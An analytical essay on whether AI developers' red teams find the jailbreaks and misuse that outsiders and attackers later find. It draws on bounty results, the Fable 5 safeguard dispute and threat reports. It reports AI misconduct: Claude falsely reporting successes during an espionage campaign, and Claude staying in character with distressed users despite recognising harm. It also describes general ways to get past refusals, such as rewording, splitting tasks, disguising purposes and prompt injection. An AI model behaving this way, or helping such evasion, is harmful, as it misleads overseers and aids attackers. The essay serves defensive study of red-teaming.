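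Red teams often based their tests on lists rather than on how people use the product. A risk management expert who tested a government chatbot received four to five thousand sensitive terms and wrote prompts to see whether the chatbot would repeat them. A tester at a social media company said that his team's discussions didn't go beyond its assigned keywords. Such a team could find every failure on its list and still miss almost all the failures that users encounter.

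Eleven participants said that testing began only after the software was built, and four said it started just before release. Flaws found that late are expensive to fix. One tester said that on the fifth day of an exercise, his boss hinted that the defenders ought to win. Another said managers ordered his team to stop attacking a weather prediction system after the team exposed a flaw that the defenders couldn't repair.

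Working closely with developers can also narrow what internal testers look for. One participant thought that testers who know how a model was trained look for failures that follow from the training and become less creative. If they share the developers' blind spots in this way, they would find fewer of the failures that outsiders find.

Ren and colleagues recruited their participants through social networks and personal referrals, and all the participants worked in China, so Anthropic and OpenAI may operate differently. The interviews also can't show how many failures the teams missed, or whether involving users would have uncovered them. But they offer a plausible reason why a competent team might never test the ways ordinary users use a model.

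Many participants doubted that automation would fill the gap. Of the 15 in the main group of interviews, 11 had high hopes for automated tools but didn't rely on the ones available, which they called inaccurate or unsuited to their needs. Those tools have probably improved since, but better automated attacks still wouldn't show a team which harms users care about.

### Whether breadth should be the aim

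A developer could reply that it never meant to find most of the failures outsiders will find, because a sensible red team looks for the few that could lead to a catastrophe and leaves many of the others for users and researchers to report. Anthropic, for example, worries more about universal jailbreaks than narrow ones because a universal jailbreak allows harm on a larger scale without a new jailbreak for each task.

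A narrow search for the most damaging failures can be worth far more than a broad search. Suppose that a team has 1,000 hours. If it searches broadly, it will find 50 failures that would each do $10,000 of damage, or $500,000 in total. If it searches narrowly, it has a 10% chance of finding one failure that would do $100 million of damage, which is worth $10 million on average. The narrow search is therefore worth twenty times as much, even though it has a 90% chance of finding nothing and leaving the team with a recall of zero.

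I see no flaw in that reasoning, but it supports spending more on catastrophic harms, not spending everything on them.

 The thousandth hour on one danger will usually achieve less than the first hour on a danger that nobody has examined.

A developer that concentrates on catastrophic harms also has to decide whether a model can cause them, which is partly a matter of judgement. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 couldn't replace the scarce experts needed to develop a new biological weapon, but called this a much less clear judgement than for earlier models. For version 5.2, Mowshowitz quotes an exercise in which graders estimated that people would need 15 working days to reproduce the participants' work without the model, up from 8.4 days for Opus 5.5. No report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz agrees that the model fell short of the threshold but complains that Anthropic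 didn't say clearly what result would have crossed it.

Release decisions also depend on who gets which version. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) invites organisations in cybersecurity and biomedical research to apply for Mythos 5.2 through expanded verification programmes. As more applicants pass verification, tests of Fable's safeguards cover a smaller share of the ways someone could misuse the underlying model.

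A red team may have low recall for minor failures because it gave them low priority, but that doesn't excuse low recall for the harms it put first, so it makes sense to measure recall separately for each kind of harm. Cybersecurity was one of Anthropic's priorities for Fable 5, so the failures that AISI and Trajectory Labs found there are a fairer test of its internal team than a complaint about bad advice on dating apps would be.

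## What outside testers found once the model or safeguard was public

Anthropic has twice published the results of invited testing and then had outsiders attack the same kind of safeguard in public. In early 2025 the safeguard was a set of classifiers meant to block help with weapons of mass destruction, and in June 2026 it was the protection around Fable 5. Outsiders got through within a week both times, but they obtained very different things.

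### The bounty and the demonstration of 2025

Constitutional Classifiers are safety classifiers that Anthropic trains largely on examples written by a language model from a list of permitted and forbidden subjects. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, tested a prototype through a bug bounty. They chose 405 people from 800 applicants and asked them to get Claude 3.5 Sonnet to answer ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An answer counted if it had at least half the detail that a model without safeguards would give. The participants sent in 113 reports, but none of them got the model to answer all ten questions.

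Anthropic then opened a demonstration to the public from 3 to 10 February 2025. The company's web post *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that nobody got the model to answer all eight of the demonstration's questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

| | Invited bounty | Public demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 183 active | 339 |
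| Estimated effort | 4,720 hours | 3,700 hours |
| Duration | Two months | Seven days |
| Questions | Ten, on four kinds of weapon | Eight, on chemical weapons |
| Feedback | Which answers passed, usually with one retry | An automatic verdict on each answer |
| Top reward | $15,000 for a report | $20,000 for the first universal jailbreak |
| Participants who answered everything | 0 | 4 |
| Universal jailbreaks | 0 | 1, and 1 borderline |

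The numbers of participants are not quite comparable. In the bounty, active participants were those who had made at least 15 requests and been blocked at least three times. The demonstration's figure of 339 is the same as the number of people who passed the first question, so it may leave out everyone who failed that question. The bounty's hours are also uncertain, with a 90% confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417.

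The two groups were probably attacking different versions. The prototype in the bounty refused about 44% of the ordinary traffic on Anthropic's website, too much for a usable product. By February Anthropic had an improved version covering chemical weapons that added only 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate. The demonstration also covered chemical weapons, so it presumably used this version or a similar one.

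Before the public demonstration, the improved method had looked at least as strong as the prototype. Sharma and colleagues tried a sample of the bounty prompts on classifiers built with the new method, and fewer succeeded. They warned that nobody had designed those prompts to beat the new classifiers. The demonstration confirmed their concern, since people who could adapt their attacks to the new system got through it in a week.

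Anthropic pointed out that the demonstration's automatic grader made the attack easier by giving immediate feedback. Someone trying to make a chemical weapon would have to follow the model's instructions to find out whether they worked. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although with a real product it could have watched for people who repeatedly triggered them and fixed the weak points.

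The bounty and the demonstration differed in so many ways that it shows very little that the bounty produced no universal jailbreaks and the demonstration produced one. If the bounty's participants had found them at the demonstration's rate of one per 3,700 hours, they would have had a 28% chance of finding none in 4,720 hours. Luck is a less likely explanation for why four people answered every question in the demonstration and nobody did in the bounty. At the demonstration's rate of four per 3,700 hours, the chance of that happening to nobody in the bounty was under 1%, if the successes were independent. The demonstration was therefore probably easier to beat, though the figures can't separate the effect of the new version from those of the grader and the shorter list of questions.

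The bounty's result of zero also depends on what counts as part of the system. One report appeared to contain a universal jailbreak, but Sharma and colleagues traced it to a mistake in how they had connected the classifier to the model. Participants could still receive up to 128 more tokens (word fragments) after the classifier flagged an answer. Sharma and colleagues excluded the report because the classifier itself had worked. But an attacker wouldn't care which component had failed, and a developer would want a red team to find this sort of failure.

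How much the two groups' findings overlapped depends on what counts as a match. At least three of the four broad approaches that Anthropic lists as most successful in the demonstration also appear in Sharma and colleagues' account of what the invited bounty participants tried. Judged by approach, these participants had already found most of what worked for the public. But they had not found any one jailbreak that got the model to answer every question, which was the failure Anthropic cared about.

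Both groups were outsiders, so the episode doesn't compare an internal red team with outside attackers. Anthropic's staff had attacked earlier prototypes, and Sharma and colleagues used some of those attacks in their automated tests, but they don't list them in a form that can be compared with the winning jailbreaks.

### Later versions of the classifiers

Anthropic kept running bounties as it changed the design. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compares four versions on eight questions about the same kinds of weapon. In the paper, a jailbreak is high-risk if it gets the model to answer more than five of the eight questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model gives. In the table, a jailbreak is universal if it gets the model to answer all eight.

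| Version | Attempts | High-risk jailbreaks | Universal jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for requests and answers, as in 2025 | 695,000 | 13 | 4 |
| One classifier that reads both together | 226,000 | 2 | 1 |
| A cheap classifier, then a stronger one | 569,000 | 5 | 0 |
| Production version | 198,000 | 1 | 0 |

In this longer test, testers found four universal jailbreaks in the same basic design that had none in the 2025 bounty, taking about 27 hours on average to find each one. The two systems were not identical, because Cunningham and colleagues had retrained the classifiers and were protecting a newer model. Still, one bounty without a universal jailbreak was clearly not good evidence that the design would prevent them.

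The production version had the lowest rate of high-risk jailbreaks, but it faced the fewest attempts. If it had been no better than the 2025 design, there would still have been a 32% chance of seeing no universal jailbreak in 198,000 attempts, and a 12% chance of seeing at most one high-risk jailbreak. The production version may well be stronger, but about 1,700 hours of testing was not enough to show that.

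The paper's cleanest comparison is in a footnote about the third version. Bounty participants made 569,000 attempts on it and found no universal jailbreak. Expert red teamers working outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks, using substantial effort and automated tools, so the bounty's recall against those experts was zero for this kind of failure. Both groups attacked the same system, so the difference must come from the people, their tools, their time or chance. In 2025 it might also have come from a change of version. Cunningham and colleagues don't say how many hours the experts spent or whether they worked for Anthropic.

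### Fable 5's first three days

Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards also combine a probe with a classifier. But attackers and defenders often make the same requests in cybersecurity, which made it much harder to agree on whether outsiders had found a failure.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Within 48 hours, a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have bypassed its safeguards and obtained material on cyberattacks, chemistry and explosives. Europa Press' *Vulneran la seguridad de Claude Fable 5 en menos de 48 horas* (2026) presented the claim as fact. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports the company's reply that overcoming the model's own refusals does not disable the separate classifiers that guard against the worst harms. Anthropic also said the outputs that actually came from Fable 5 contained only general information already in public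 sources.

Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion. But Pliny's evidence was mostly screenshots, which can't prove which model wrote a text. Someone listing Fable 5's failures from press reports would have counted his claim anyway.

A second outside result, which attracted less attention, came from 0DIN, which runs a bug bounty for generative AI and tries every jailbreak in its catalogue on each new model. Hall (2026), in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11*, reports that 11 of them worked on Fable 5 on the first day, compared with 91 on Opus 4.8 and 130 on Opus 4.7. Before release, an unnamed partner of Anthropic had tried 30 public jailbreaks on the final safeguards, and none got a harmful request answered.

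Both results could be right. Hall doesn't say what the 11 jailbreaks produced, and it may have been material that Fable 5's classifiers were never meant to stop. The fall from 91 to 11 is also hard to interpret, because 0DIN lost access to Fable 5 before it finished testing. 0DIN also sells a tool for this kind of scan, which gives it a reason to emphasize the number. But if even one of the 11 produced something Anthropic meant to block, outsiders had found that failure before the model existed, and a developer with the same catalogue could have found it in an afternoon.

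The most important finding came from Amazon researchers, who got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an exploit. Kahn (2026) reports in *‘Fix this code’* that the finding reached the Trump administration partly through a phone call from Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, and that it isn't clear when Amazon first told Anthropic.

On 12 June the US Commerce Department imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Fortune (2026), these barred Anthropic from giving access to any foreign national, including its own employees. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationalities in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

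The shutdown also ended the public test after three days. On 30 June Anthropic wrote that nobody had yet discovered a universal jailbreak for Fable 5. But in 2025 the public took more than five days to find one for a system with a narrower task, so three days without a discovery would have been weak evidence that none existed, even if every user had been looking.

### What the Amazon report showed

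Anthropic defended Fable 5 with a safety margin. A classifier sometimes misjudges requests close to the line between what it allows and what it blocks, so Anthropic sets the line to also block many requests that are probably harmless. A harmful request then has to look very innocent to get through. The margin also means that people with legitimate work get refusals, and Anthropic made it larger for Fable 5 than at any earlier launch.

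Anthropic classified every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported by the end of June as minor, meaning that the user receives something the classifier should have blocked but that is probably harmless. Narrow harmful jailbreaks, which unlock a specific dangerous behaviour, are more serious, and universal jailbreaks are more serious still.

The wider the margin, the more harmless behaviour the developer tries to block, and the more chances outsiders have to obtain something it blocks. A developer with no margin would have no minor jailbreaks, but dangerous requests would get through more often. Comparing two companies by the number of jailbreaks reported against them would therefore penalise the more cautious one.

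To support its claim that Amazon's jailbreak was minor, Anthropic gave the same problems to other models. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the same vulnerabilities. All eight models Anthropic tried could reproduce the demonstration of the exploit, including the smaller, older Haiku 4.5.

This is good evidence that the answers Amazon obtained would have given an attacker very little, but weaker evidence about what else the technique could have obtained. The researchers used code with vulnerabilities that were already public and new code in which they had planted flaws. Such a test could hardly have shown Fable 5 finding a flaw that other models couldn't, even if the technique would have allowed it. The classifiers might have intervened on harder problems, but the comparison with weaker models doesn't show whether they would have.

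The description of the test code comes from Katie Moussouris, who founded Luta Security and helped write the international standards for disclosing vulnerabilities. Anthropic had asked her to review the Amazon report, and she believed she was the only outside expert who had read it. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she argues that the researchers had asked for help that defenders need every day and that this was not a bypass. She also thought Anthropic couldn't block such requests without making the model worse at defence.

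In her account, however, Fable 5 had refused a more direct request about the same code, so the researchers then got help that the safeguards had just withheld. Kahn adds that the model had to find the flaws before it could help with them, so an attacker could learn where they were from the same answers. The developer may therefore have meant to block this help even if it is ordinary work for a defender.

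About 100 security professionals signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. Their view is some evidence of how useful the model was to defenders and what other models could already do, but it is weaker evidence about the report itself, because Moussouris says her colleagues had not read it.

The government treated the finding as a matter of national security but gave few reasons in public. Anthropic said the letter it received contained no specific details and that officials had described the jailbreak only verbally. Politics may also have played a part. Kahn cites an Axios report in which an unnamed source suggested that Anthropic's choice of Moussouris as reviewer had worsened tensions with the White House, where an official regarded her as a partisan Democrat. The export controls are therefore poor evidence that the failure was severe, though the government may have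 had information it didn't share.

In July, Anthropic published a list of what its cybersecurity classifiers should and should not block, which helps sort out the disagreement. Repairing simple or already known vulnerabilities is listed as benign, so Moussouris was right about that part. Finding vulnerabilities that other models can also find is a low-risk use, which the classifiers often block as part of the safety margin. But developing exploits is a high-risk use that Anthropic intends to block, and the report demonstrated one exploit.

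That one output is the strongest reason to count the Amazon finding as a failure. Moussouris describes the researchers' work as scripts for testing the repairs, which took several manual steps, while Anthropic describes code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. The same script could be both, since the obvious way to check a repair is to try the attack again. By Anthropic's own description and list, Amazon found a real but small failure.

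### Missed, or known and accepted?

Anthropic released Fable 5 knowing that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had found a jailbreak for it. According to SC Media, that jailbreak worked on single questions about finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. Amazon's researchers obtained similar help. If jailbreaks that unlock the same kind of help count as the same failure, then Anthropic had also known about and accepted the failure Amazon found.

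If the match rule requires the same technique, the answer is less certain. Anthropic has described AISI's jailbreak only in general terms, and nothing public ties it to Amazon's. Anthropic also had a strong motive in June to show that its testers had already found and assessed this exact bypass, since that would have supported its argument that the matter was minor. It didn't mention such a finding in either of its two statements that month, which suggests that there wasn't one. This isn't conclusive, because a company whose product the government has just restricted might not want to say that it had known about the problem.

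Anthropic had probably accepted this class of failure but missed this particular case. To get full credit for foreseeing it, a developer would need to show that it had considered how easily people might come across the failure. AISI's jailbreak came from specialists who set out to break the safeguards, while Amazon's researchers, by Moussouris's account, got their results with requests that any programmer might make. Accepting the first kind of failure doesn't obviously mean accepting the second, even if both lead to the same answers.

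Anthropic's goal was narrower than finding every jailbreak. It wrote that it and its safety partners aimed to find the major ones before anyone else did, and to fix them before malicious people could use them. The Amazon finding is consistent with that goal if Anthropic was right to call it minor. However, the developer decides which jailbreaks are major, and it does so after learning who found them.

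No malicious use of the Amazon technique came to light in June. Anthropic said on 12 June that it had received no reports of a jailbreak that led to harm, and its review of recent usage found no sign that anyone had bypassed the safeguards to produce truly dangerous content. It keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days to look for such cases. However, the company reviewed the usage itself, within days of the release, and a jailbreak built from ordinary-looking requests would be among the hardest to recognise in the logs.

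### The repair and the later record

When Fable 5 came back on 1 July, it had a new classifier that Anthropic had trained to recognise the behaviour in the Amazon report. The classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases and passes blocked requests to Opus 4.8, a weaker model. The Commerce Department had imposed controls because of a gap in the old safeguards, but Anthropic said that researchers at the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had tested both the old and new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong.

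Moussouris had predicted that any attempt to block the behaviour would weaken the model for defenders. She was partly right, because the new classifier raises more false alarms during routine coding and debugging. She was too pessimistic about whether Anthropic could block the technique, though the 99% figure applies only to the technique in the report. AI Safety Newsletter's *AISN #76* describes the jailbreak as "now addressed", which is fair for that technique but doesn't cover others that lead to the same answers. Browser makers have had the same problem when a patch stopped a demonstrated attack but left a closely related one open.

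Anthropic also opened a programme on HackerOne, a bug bounty platform, where researchers can submit possible cybersecurity jailbreaks of Fable 5. The programme could become the best source of evidence on what the red team missed, because each submission would be dated and Anthropic could check it against its internal records. The company does not appear to have published any results as of November 2026.

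Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that in August Anthropic cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false alarms, while still blocking subjects such as virology and toxicology. A prompt that got a harmless biology answer past the safeguards in June would have been a minor jailbreak, but by September the same prompt might have been allowed. Anyone comparing outsiders' findings with an internal list would need to know which settings applied on the day of each finding.

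Fable 5.1 followed in September. In its system card, Anthropic states that it has found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak. Critical is the highest of the five levels on the scale Anthropic proposed in July, so if the card uses that scale, the statement doesn't rule out jailbreaks at the four lower levels. A jailbreak like Amazon's would probably be rated at the lowest level, which covers jailbreaks that give an attacker nothing beyond what existing tools offer. AISI also did not take part in the pre-release tests of Fable 5.1.

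New versions arrive so quickly that outsiders get little time with each one. Fable 5 was public for three days in June and then again for about two months before 5.1 appeared, and 5.2 came out in November. Skilled attackers presumably move on to the newest model, so some of the harder failures in each version may go undiscovered. That would make the internal red team's recall look better than it would after a year of attacks on the same system.

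## What malicious users do with released models

Malicious users rarely publish what they get an AI model to do. Most public evidence about them comes from threat reports, in which AI companies describe accounts they have banned and what the account holders were trying to do.

These reports cover only the people the company caught, and the company chooses which cases to describe. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, says its cases are the most notable and novel ones and "aren't typical misuse." We therefore can't use it to estimate what share of misuse takes any particular form.

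Company reports also probably understate how much misuse consists of ordinary-looking requests, because of how companies catch people. An openly malicious request may set off a classifier, while a careful person whose requests look ordinary may never attract attention. Some of the people in Anthropic's report were careless, such as Iranian propagandists who disguised their location with VPNs and foreign phone numbers but repeatedly told Claude where they worked. In at least two other cases, Anthropic found the operation after an outside tip.

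### The picture in 2023 and 2024

An earlier study, *Generative AI Misuse* (Marchal, Xu and colleagues, 2024), collected about 200 incidents that the media reported between January 2023 and March 2024. It separated incidents in which someone exploited what a model could already do from those in which someone attacked the model itself, for example with a jailbreak. Most incidents were of the first kind and took very little technical skill. People commonly faked someone's likeness or fabricated evidence, often to sway public opinion or make money.

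The sample probably contains too few jailbreaks, because journalists are much more likely to notice a fake video of a politician than a jailbreak that helped somebody write malware. Still, most of the people in the sample did not need a jailbreak.

### Who the attackers were in 2026

In the newer reports, Anthropic's cases include suspected state-sponsored hackers, criminals, spyware vendors, propaganda institutions and individuals with political motives. They wanted things like military secrets, ransom payments, votes and lists of dissidents to watch.

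Many malicious users used AI for routine parts of work they were already doing. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a scam network, apparently in Cambodia, that tried to make its existing work more efficient and less prone to error. In August 2026, TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT* reported that criminals in the Cambodian town of Poipet used ChatGPT for romance fraud, fake investments and bogus police scams.

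Google found that state-backed groups used AI in late 2025 to write code, gather information about targets and research publicly known vulnerabilities, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Nation-State Hackers Embrace Gemini AI for Malicious Campaigns, Google Finds*. In February, Google (2026) said it had not seen such groups attack frontier models or AI products directly, though private firms had often tried to extract its models' capabilities.

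Later in the year, attackers used AI for more of the work. CyberInsider, citing Google, reports that a criminal used several AI agents to build and launch a large credential-theft operation in under six hours. By November, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reported that attackers were increasingly moving from basic prompting to teams of autonomous agents.

One of the few counts of malicious use comes from Anthropic's analysis of 832 accounts it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. According to a law firm's summary, Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), 67.3% of them, or about 560, used AI for offensive tooling such as malware. This mix is very different from that of incidents reported in the media, but the analysis covers only accounts banned for cyber misuse, so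 it would not include fake videos and romance scams.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

In November 2025, Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* described the best-known AI-run attack. A group that Anthropic believed was sponsored by the Chinese state used Claude Code, the company's programming agent, against about thirty organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and broke into a few of them.

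Human operators chose the targets and approved the important steps. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the remaining work, which included looking for weaknesses, testing ways to break in and sorting stolen data. It mostly used widely available security tools. It also falsely reported some successes, so the operators had to check its results.

The campaign depended on getting past a safeguard, because Claude would have refused an open request to help with espionage. The operators hid the purpose of the work, and each task looked like something a legitimate security tester might request. A model usually can't check who is asking or on whose authority, so a red team could easily find this general weakness. Fixing it without turning away honest security testers is much harder.

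Anthropic says the same way of working has since spread to every class of attacker it investigated. In spring 2026, a single French-speaking activist used Claude against 42 political parties, media outlets and related organisations, and broke into at least 14 of them.

### How much depended on defeating a safeguard

Anthropic does not count its cases by how the actors got help, but its descriptions allow a rough grouping.

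| How the actor got help | Examples from Anthropic's report |
|---|---|
| Made requests that looked ordinary | Dating-app personas, Kenyan political posts, purchasing for Russian defence customers |
| Met a refusal, then reworded or divided the request | A Chinese list of citizens to control, Iranian malware, a Malaysian election platform |
| Used a weaker or more permissive model | Research on bird flu and on the chikungunya virus |
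| Worked in an area the classifier was not meant to block | Research on venoms and toxins |

The dating apps are the clearest example of misuse through ordinary requests. A Chinese studio used Claude to run more than 4,700 fake personas, which talked to at least 25,000 people in two weeks while the studio advertised its service as fully human. Its instructions to Claude looked like those for any role-playing companion, and no single conversation revealed the fraud, so a red team that tested the same instructions would have found the product acceptable.

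However, in a few of the conversations Anthropic sampled, Claude's reasoning identified the harm, but Claude stayed in character. Some of the users had disclosed a serious illness or acute distress. A red team could have found that failure with a well-chosen test conversation, even if it knew nothing about the business behind the app.

Deceiving the model was even less necessary in the Kenyan case, where one person had Claude write political posts in batches of 50 and used the same template to advertise shops.

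Users often got around Claude's refusals. Claude declined to produce a report on people whom Chinese police wanted to control, but named ten private citizens as targets after the user asked in a different way. In an Iranian case, it refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests, but the safeguards were less consistent when the user divided the work into small pieces and spread it over several sessions. A test of single, blunt requests would have recorded a 90% refusal rate without covering the way this user worked.

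Other actors got around the safeguards by using a different model. A platform that sold AI access to virologists used a competitor's model for biology prompts that Claude would refuse, and the platform's developer wrote a test to make sure those prompts never reached Claude. A researcher planning experiments on bird flu used two of Anthropic's weaker models because the safeguards on its stronger models blocked such work. Anthropic counts this as a success for the safeguards, which did limit how much help the researcher got. But the platform's customers could still get answers from the competitor's model, and a red team's record of Claude's failures would not include them.

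Almost all the actors in closed regions also evaded the rules about who may open an account. They used VPNs, false identities, resellers and stolen API keys, which are codes that let a program use a model at the key owner's expense. Criminals linked to the ShinyHunters group used one victim's key to run attacks for about three weeks. A red team that studies only the model's answers would never find these failures of Anthropic's controls.

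An operation can also have a large effect with little help from a model. In October 2026 OpenAI banned accounts behind a Russian operation that ran a fake research centre in Latin America. It rated the operation Category 5, the first it had disrupted at that level. *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that the operators mainly used ChatGPT to write internal reports to a superior. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that they also used it to make fake leaked documents. But much of the centre's published material seems to have been original work by local employees who didn't know they were working for Russians.

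The finding by Marchal and colleagues therefore still holds in part, because many people misuse models by asking for ordinary things. But someone with modest skills can now do more. The French-speaking activist's campaign, for example, would once have needed a team. Some of the 2026 actors were already skilled. The Yemeni group that used Claude to write guidance software for rockets had the hardware and enough expertise to test-fire one.

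Apart from one case of copying, none of the misuse in Anthropic's report involved Fable or Mythos, the models with the most heavily tested safeguards. Those safeguards may have driven attackers to weaker models. But Fable was open to the public for only about two of the nine months, and Anthropic may not have caught everyone who misused it. The report is therefore weak evidence about whether Fable's red team found the failures that attackers would find.

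### Why attackers reuse what works

An attacker who already has a working method has little reason to look for another. *The Work-Averse Cyberattacker Model* (Allodi, Massacci and Williams, 2022) develops this idea by assuming that building a new attack has a large fixed cost, so an attacker builds one only when it will bring in enough extra money.

Suppose an attacker has N possible targets worth v each. The old method works on a share p of them, and a new one would work on those and some others, bringing the share to q. If the new method costs C to develop, it is worth building only if:

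(q − p) × N × v > C

An attacker with 1,000 targets worth $50 each earns $30,000 from an old method that works on 60% of them. A new method that works on 65% would add only $2,500, so the attacker will keep using the old one if the new one costs $5,000 to develop. If defenders then cut the old method's success rate to 10%, the new one would add $27,500 and be worth developing.

The model predicts that large-scale attackers will mostly use one vulnerability per version of a program, prefer those that are easy to exploit, and be slow to adopt new ones. Allodi and colleagues found all three patterns in records of about two million attacks. Attackers are known to exploit only a small share of published vulnerabilities, which is consistent with these patterns.

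A bug bounty rewards the opposite behaviour, because it pays for new failures and usually pays nothing for duplicates. Suppose 100 jailbreaks work on a model, 10 of them are already public, and testers and attackers are equally capable of finding any of the 100. If the testers submit 20 of the 90 unpublished jailbreaks and the attackers use three of the public ones, the two groups have no jailbreaks in common despite having the same skills.

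In the earlier probability model, this makes the covariance negative. Testers have the least reason to submit the failures that attackers are most likely to use.

The same example shows how this zero could mislead. If the developer tried all ten public jailbreaks before release and recorded the results, it knew about every jailbreak the attackers used, and its recall is 100%. Someone who compared the attacks only with new bounty submissions would get 0%. Attackers who avoid extra work should be easier for a developer to anticipate, provided it keeps testing old and easy methods after they stop being interesting.

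In one example of reuse from Anthropic's report, a Russian-speaking criminal found a way into an AI company's systems and tried it on about thirty AI companies in four days, with small changes for each. The criminal wanted access to an unreleased Claude model and never got it. Anthropic says the attacks in the report used familiar methods such as stolen passwords and phishing, and that none depended on an entirely new technique.

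Some of the flaws that malicious users worked on with Claude, however, were new to the software's makers, though they may have been familiar in type. The French-speaking activist used Claude to develop an attack in a single session, then broke into at least four websites through a previously undocumented flaw in WordPress, a popular program for running websites. A group in China had Claude look for flaws in security products around the clock, and one of its automated searches produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month.

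These cases fit the model if AI has made C much smaller. When a new attack takes an afternoon instead of months, even a small gain can justify it. The 2022 predictions may therefore become less accurate as AI models improve, and attackers may start to search more like testers.

A large enough reward can also lead malicious users to search as widely as a red team. Anthropic accuses seven Chinese AI labs of distillation, which here means covertly collecting Claude's answers to train their own models. One lab sent over 12,000 requests, each with a different technique for getting Claude to reveal its reasoning. Most of the techniques failed, but the lab then used the successful ones in a larger campaign.

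Testers and attackers are sometimes the same people. One ShinyHunters criminal claimed to have collected bug bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies that they had broken into and extorted. The criminal also seems to have searched other people's bounty submissions for information about targets. A match between testers' and attackers' findings that arose this way would not count as a rediscovery.

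### Jailbreaks collected from ordinary conversations

Threat reports seldom give the wording of a jailbreak, so researchers have looked for jailbreaks in large collections of chatbot conversations. In *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024), Jiang, Rao and colleagues used a language model to identify the tactics in conversations where users had tried to get around a refusal without being hired or told to do so. They extracted about 105,000 examples and grouped similar ones into some 5,700 clusters.

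The users' conversations contained a wider range of tactics than the jailbreak datasets researchers had been using. Jiang and colleagues combined the users' tactics into new attacks, which were more varied and often more successful than attacks from existing automated methods. This suggests that the red teams of the time were missing many tactics the public had already thought of.

The comparison doesn't give a recall figure for any company's red team. The datasets were public, and a developer's private list might have contained many more tactics. A large crowd will also produce more variety than a small team, even if each person is less skilled. Most of the crowd probably wasn't malicious, since people try to get around refusals out of curiosity or annoyance, or because the chatbot refused something harmless.

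Jiang and colleagues counted every tactic they could find, but a lazy attacker needs only one. A red team could miss thousands of users' tactics and still know all the ones that criminals rely on. Checking this would require weighting each tactic by how often people used it to do harm, which only the companies that hold the conversations could do.

### When the victim's AI tool is the way in

All these people used a model to help with their own plans. An attacker can also take over an AI tool that the victim already trusts. The criminal who targeted thirty AI companies began this way, using prompt injection to plant instructions in material that one company's automated testing system would read. This gave the criminal the credentials the system held, including API keys for several AI providers.

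In late October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. According to Futurism's account of Binance's own investigation, they prepared for months, held sham job interviews and hijacked an AI tool. The Record reported in November that the FBI blamed North Korea for the theft.

The tool belonged to Binance. Ori Segal, a security executive, told The Jerusalem Post that it was the only new element in the theft and that the other steps needed no AI. If he is right, testing what Binance's tool could do if an attacker gained control of it would have been more useful than looking for ingenious new ways attackers might use AI.

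An AI developer's red team could not have done that test properly without knowing what access Binance had given the tool, so the recall that matters here is that of Binance's internal red team. That team also faced attackers who would find months of preparation worthwhile, because billions of dollars were at stake.

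## Failures that ordinary use reaches

Some failures happen in ordinary use, without an attacker. A chatbot may encourage a user's bad idea because agreement tends to please people, or a coding assistant may break a rule to finish its task, even though the user wanted neither.

A red team can miss failures that occur in ordinary use because it usually tests whether anyone can make the model do something forbidden, and one success is enough to show that. For ordinary use, a developer needs to know how often the model behaves badly when nobody wants it to, which depends on millions of requests that no tester wrote. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the safety tests that could block a release mostly covered direct harm by malicious users, so a model could pass them all and still harm people who meant well.

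### The arithmetic of scale

Suppose a model does something harmful in one query out of a million, at random. If testers send it 10,000 queries of the kind that users send, the chance that they see the behaviour at least once is:

1 − (1 − 0.000001)^10,000 ≈ 1%

If a behaviour occurs in one in a million queries and users send 100 million queries a day, it will appear about 100 times a day. The testers would have needed about three million queries for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

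A system that passes every test can also still do a lot of harm. If none of the 10,000 test queries produces a failure, the testers can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 0.03%. At 100 million queries a day, there could still be up to about 30,000 failures a day.

Real failures are seldom spread so evenly, which helps testers who know where to look. Suppose one conversation in 10,000 is of a certain kind, and the model fails in 1% of those and never in any others. The overall rate is still one in a million, but a tester who tries that kind of conversation 300 times has a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. The hard part is thinking of the right kind of conversation. Rerunning real conversations on a new model, or forecasting rare behaviour from more common behaviour, relies less on the testers' imagination.

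Rarity doesn't explain every miss, however. One of the best-documented failures in ordinary use was so common that it was clear within days of release.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

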